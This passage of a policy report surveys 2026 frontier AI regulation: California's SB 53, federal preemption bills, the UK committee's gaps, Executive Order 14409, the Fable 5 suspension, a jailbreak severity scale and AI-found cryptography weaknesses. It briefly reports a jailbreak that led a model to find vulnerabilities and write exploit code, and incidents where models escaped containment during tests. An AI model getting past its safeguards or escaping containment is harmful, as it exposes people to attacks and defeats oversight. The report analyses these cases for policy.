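Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for such risks, what thresholds they use and how they respond. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must notify an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

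SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though it doesn't give the state power to stop a release. What the duty covers depends heavily on how the company words the promise. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking, but had not applied the safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour that its framework seemed to require at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

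A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes changes visible, but the company can still weaken a requirement just before it would apply to a model.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge, and the state then gains evidence for better rules. The report acknowledges that California still needs a stronger system of outside assessment, fuller incident reports and a response to the automation of AI research. Without outside assessment, the state has little means of verifying what companies report.

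The RAISE Act that New York lawmakers first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. Illinois has since enacted a law with the same main elements as the other two, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute usually favours free markets, but it considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

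### Federal attempts to override state law

Some members of Congress want a single federal law to replace the state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that states would temporarily lose some of their power over AI and, in exchange, the federal government would begin to regulate the largest developers. States could still regulate how people use AI, but not how developers build it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*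 (2026) notes that critics consider development the most important part to regulate for safety.

The draft's federal duties resembled California's, with the same $500 million revenue test. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft also required audits by private organisations that CAISI would license, and set a penalty of $1 million per violation. The audit requirement made the draft stronger than SB 53 on outside checks, but a $1 million fine is trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

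Obernolte followed with a bill in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted their own bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Support for overriding state laws then weakened. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act sets a federal minimum instead. California also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories that month. By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws.

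*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim et al., 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, based on tests by independent organisations. The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use. It would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

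Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At AISI's faster estimated rate, hacking time horizons would grow about 14-fold in that time.

### Proposals after the incidents of 2026

Supporters of stricter laws now cite the summer's incidents at least as often as test scores. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that House members planned to introduce days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, cited the incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

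The incidents are strong evidence that developers and testers can fail to contain their models, so they directly support rules on containment and incident reporting. They are less helpful for deciding which models the government should keep off the market, since several of the failures happened during tests, with safeguards off or internet access on by mistake.

#### The UK committee

The UK has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements. For example, the government has no legal right to access models, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a model's deployment. Nor has anyone defined which harms are unacceptable, and officials would need that definition before they could use such a power consistently.

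The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about its safety. The reports in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from AISI are good evidence for the concern about access. A disagreement arose when OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor.

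A legal right to access would be hard to enforce because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models and the UK has no jurisdiction over them abroad. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could then release it there late or not at all. The condition also would not affect open-weight models that anyone can download from elsewhere. This is partly why the committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes the UK will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

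Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI on November 30 and published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham read from a letter AISI had just sent him, which warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go. Burnham described the day as the start of a new conversation about AI.

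#### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned US proposal, would have the government decide how dangerous each kind of model is. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on a scale of hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. They would publish the scale within six months, and it would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

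Under the plan, federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check whether safeguards match the risk. For AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, the plan adds independent testing and civil liability for companies that knowingly hide serious dangers.

OpenAI's "High" and an Anthropic threshold don't mean the same thing, and each company can revise its own definition. A common scale would fix both problems. Examiners inside each company could also reduce the pressure to reach convenient conclusions.

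The plan takes the idea from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. But nuclear categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power, which has the weaknesses described above. A model's hacking ability also depends on its scaffold and token budget, so agencies would have to specify both and reassess the model when better scaffolds appeared.

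#### When a government could act

Anthropic has lobbied Congress for its own draft bill. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could issue a "blocking order" only if a model put at least 50 people at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or threatened at least $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses similar thresholds, but to decide what developers must assess and report.

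If courts read "imminent" strictly, a capability test would almost never justify an order. A test can show that a model could take over a company's network, but not that someone is about to use it that way. By the time officials had evidence of a particular attack, it might be too late to block the model, especially if someone had already copied it.

An older Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and, within 360 days of the bill becoming law, recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the results. Testing first makes sense when lawmakers don't yet know which tests are reliable. But the models tested would be out of date by the time Congress acted on the results.

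### Cost, competition and innovation

Many opponents of these laws object to each state having its own rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that experience with other digital technologies shows that such a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". It responds to a six-principle framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, which the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats published in October 2026. Londono thinks a federal law could benefit consumers and companies, but only if it replaces the state laws.

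He is right that conflicting rules would waste effort. But the three state laws are currently similar, so a developer can probably reuse much of the same framework and testing for all of them. His argument will become stronger if California adopts shutdown powers and monitors that other states don't. A strict federal law would also address his concern, because it would make the rules uniform.

Some requirements may be impossible to meet well today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". Building them will take years. If a law demands audits first, companies may pay for reports that look rigorous but reveal little. The same objection applies to a six-month deadline for a hazard scale. It applies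 less to reporting duties, because developers already test their models and can disclose what they did, including the weaknesses of their methods.

Rules that delayed useful models or kept them off the market would also sacrifice some of the economic gain from AI. Using OECD estimates, the UK committee puts that possible gain at up to £38 billion in additional output each year, which would leave the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee uses these figures to argue for regulation, because it says people won't adopt AI they don't trust. Regulation could plausibly reduce the gain through delay or increase it through trust, but the estimates don't show which effect is larger.

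Others worry that American developers will lose ground to Chinese ones. A law might add 20 business days of testing before each release, the period that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, that delay would use up about 15% to 23% of the lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company can keep developing its next model while outsiders test the current one. A licence that took six months to obtain could use up the whole lead, and customers who didn't want to wait could turn to a foreign model that nobody had tested under the law.

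## US government action on cyber capability in 2026

The Trump administration acted three times in 2026 on evidence about AI and computer security, while Congress was still drafting bills. On June 2 it ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system for testing models' hacking ability. Ten days later it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline for almost three weeks. By early December it had reportedly asked leading developers to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private.

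### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability had made the White House reconsider its hands-off approach. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence. Agencies must protect government networks and run a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. They must also help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, which can include the models that the order treats as potentially dangerous.

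Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a testing system, which works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
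4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice and much longer than the week or less that AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The government's period also ends before trusted partners get the model, so officials could see it well before the public does.

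Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. That statement covers only section 3, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, intact.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers. A developer that expects an unwelcome result has the most reason to decline, although one that wants the government's goodwill may not feel free to do so.

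#### A framework nobody has published

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House did not release the framework, which is unclassified, and would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

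Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense, but the government could still publish its token budgets, the number of attempts per model and its margins of error. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had made Zero Energy easier to attack, which let outsiders take the fault into account. Only the people who run a classified test can notice a similar fault in it.

This problem is behind the Federation of American Scientists' objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it. The order does not clearly give the director both roles, because the sentence that assigns the director "such a determination" comes right after the one about the threshold and may not cover individual models. Either way, no outside expert has a defined role in checking the result.

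The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would help catch technical errors, but the centres work for the agencies whose judgement they would be checking, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, because organisations currently cannot tell whether they are eligible.

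On September 29 the White House added a "super intelligence" executive order and an accord with industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The August framework was still unpublished two weeks later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's questions included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments was a current issue after the dispute over AISI's access in September.

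The system may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He did not name the models or explain what the government had found in them. If he is right, test results are already influencing which models reach the market, but outsiders cannot tell whether those results justify the decisions.

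### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic suspends access for everyone |
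| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the export controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The June 12 directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all users.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to produce code demonstrating an exploit. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter did not specify its concern and that officials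 had provided only verbal evidence. In a letter on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said negotiations had made "significant progress", which helps explain why the government relented but doesn't account for its original decision.

#### What weaker models could do

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models.

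This is good evidence that the reported results added little or no marginal risk, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. If even Haiku 4.5 could do the exploit task, the task was too easy to distinguish strong models from weak ones. A more useful test would try the same technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 could exploit. Anthropic describes the technique as narrow, which suggests that it would fail on them, but hasn't published such a test. The government hasn't published any evidence that it would succeed.

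CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which later dropped the licence requirement. CAISI's favourable view of the original safeguards therefore weakens the case for the suspension, though strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

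Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding, and the flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to commitments like these, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

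#### Criticism of the suspension

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the directive "nuts". Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that the same standard, applied to every developer, would stop them all from releasing new models. That seems right, since no developer can currently prevent all jailbreaks. Testers had not yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

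Export controls were also a poor match for the danger because they restrict access by nationality, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 available to most people in the United States without fixing the weakness in its safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

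In the administration's defence, it had to act quickly if it believed that anyone in the world could use the jailbreak for serious attacks, and the testing framework wasn't due until August. It could also reverse the decision once it knew more, and it did. But before shutting the product down, officials could have asked CAISI to compare the reported results with what older models could do. Anthropic managed to check at least part of this by the evening of June 12.

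The government took a milder approach to OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. After what happened with Fable 5, a developer might reasonably doubt that it could refuse such a request. Bove (2026) described the outcome for Anthropic as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

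### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The June proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
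| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online |

Capability gain measures marginal risk, counting only what a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can already do. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain and breadth.

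The other criteria affect how much harm follows from the capability gain. An easy, well-known jailbreak gives more people access, and a broad one helps them with more kinds of attack. This suggests multiplying the scores, because a jailbreak that adds no capability creates no risk, however many people know about it. If each criterion is scored from 0 to 3, a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on the other three criteria gets 9 out of 12 when the scores are added, but 0 when they are multiplied. The June proposal did not specify how to combine the scores, though the choice could decide whether a company treats a jailbreak as urgent.

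Like other comparisons with existing models, this criterion can hide a gradual rise in risk. Once someone releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would score low.

With the scale, officials could have asked better questions in June, starting with whether other models could do the same. But it doesn't establish what score would justify taking a model offline. Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a government would want to act well before that. The companies drafting the scale would also be scoring their own failures, so an outside body would need to check the scores.

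### The cryptography findings

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that, as far as anyone knows, are extremely hard to solve without the right key. If someone finds a much faster way to solve one, no software patch can restore security, and organisations have to switch to a method based on different mathematics. Many organisations were already due to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

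Anthropic had been open about its earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Findings about encryption worried the government. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

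Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. Both companies restricted access to the findings and plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years early.

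#### A real weakness without an immediate threat

The government's public messages differed in tone. On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies jointly said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and urged operators of national security systems to switch immediately. It warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

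Both descriptions can be true. Cryptographers may call a method broken when an attack is much faster than it should be, even if it is still too slow to use. For example, the best general attack on a standard 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for encryption, takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. The discovery would be alarming because another improvement of the same size would cut that to less than two hours.

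It is unknown whether the real findings resemble this example. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, collects the public clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret result might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. But *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

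#### The reported request to pause

VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China could steal the results. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that The New York Times had earlier reported a request that OpenAI and Anthropic confine any further research to a small team working closely with the NSA.

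According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused the work, and that new rules might require security clearances and give the government a "first look" at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that officials were also considering limits on commercial users' ability to search for cryptographic weaknesses with AI. But on December 8 the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. There is therefore no agreed public account of what the agency asked for.

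A pause could give organisations the months or years they need to replace their encryption, and an attack that nobody has worked out can't be stolen. Opponents say foreign researchers will make the same discoveries anyway, leaving defenders with less warning. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts argue research controls would harm national security. Soghoian thinks a halt is unwise and won't work.

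A short pause on refining a known attack, which limits what a thief could steal, seems easier to defend than a general ban on looking for weaknesses. A general ban would also stop researchers from checking whether the replacement standards are sound, which matters a great deal when everyone is being urged to adopt them.

The NSA's advice is harder to trust because the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it could benefit from an unpublished weakness. Soghoian points out that nobody without access to classified information can know whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses. He wants NIST to speak for the government, and he wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings they are free to discuss.

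### Evidence and compulsion

The administration had the best public evidence when it took the mildest action. By June 2, AISI had tested Mythos Preview on its own cyber ranges, and academic benchmarks showed a large jump in models' ability to exploit vulnerabilities. The administration responded with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary testing system. This needed only modest evidence because it took no product off the market. The Fable 5 suspension was much more disruptive but rested on one jailbreak report, whose published results did not show that the model gave attackers anything new.

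Two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography and reported them even though the news could hurt them. Both are now spending money to replace their own encryption early. This is good evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, but it doesn't let outsiders judge how close anyone is to a practical attack or whether a research pause would reduce the danger.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for these findings than for the reasons behind the suspension. The government could explain why it thought Fable 5 was dangerous without publishing the jailbreak, and it could restore access if it was wrong, but nobody can take back a published attack on widely used encryption. The companies could still let others check their account later by publishing a hash of each written finding, as Anthropic did in April for flaws that Mythos Preview found.
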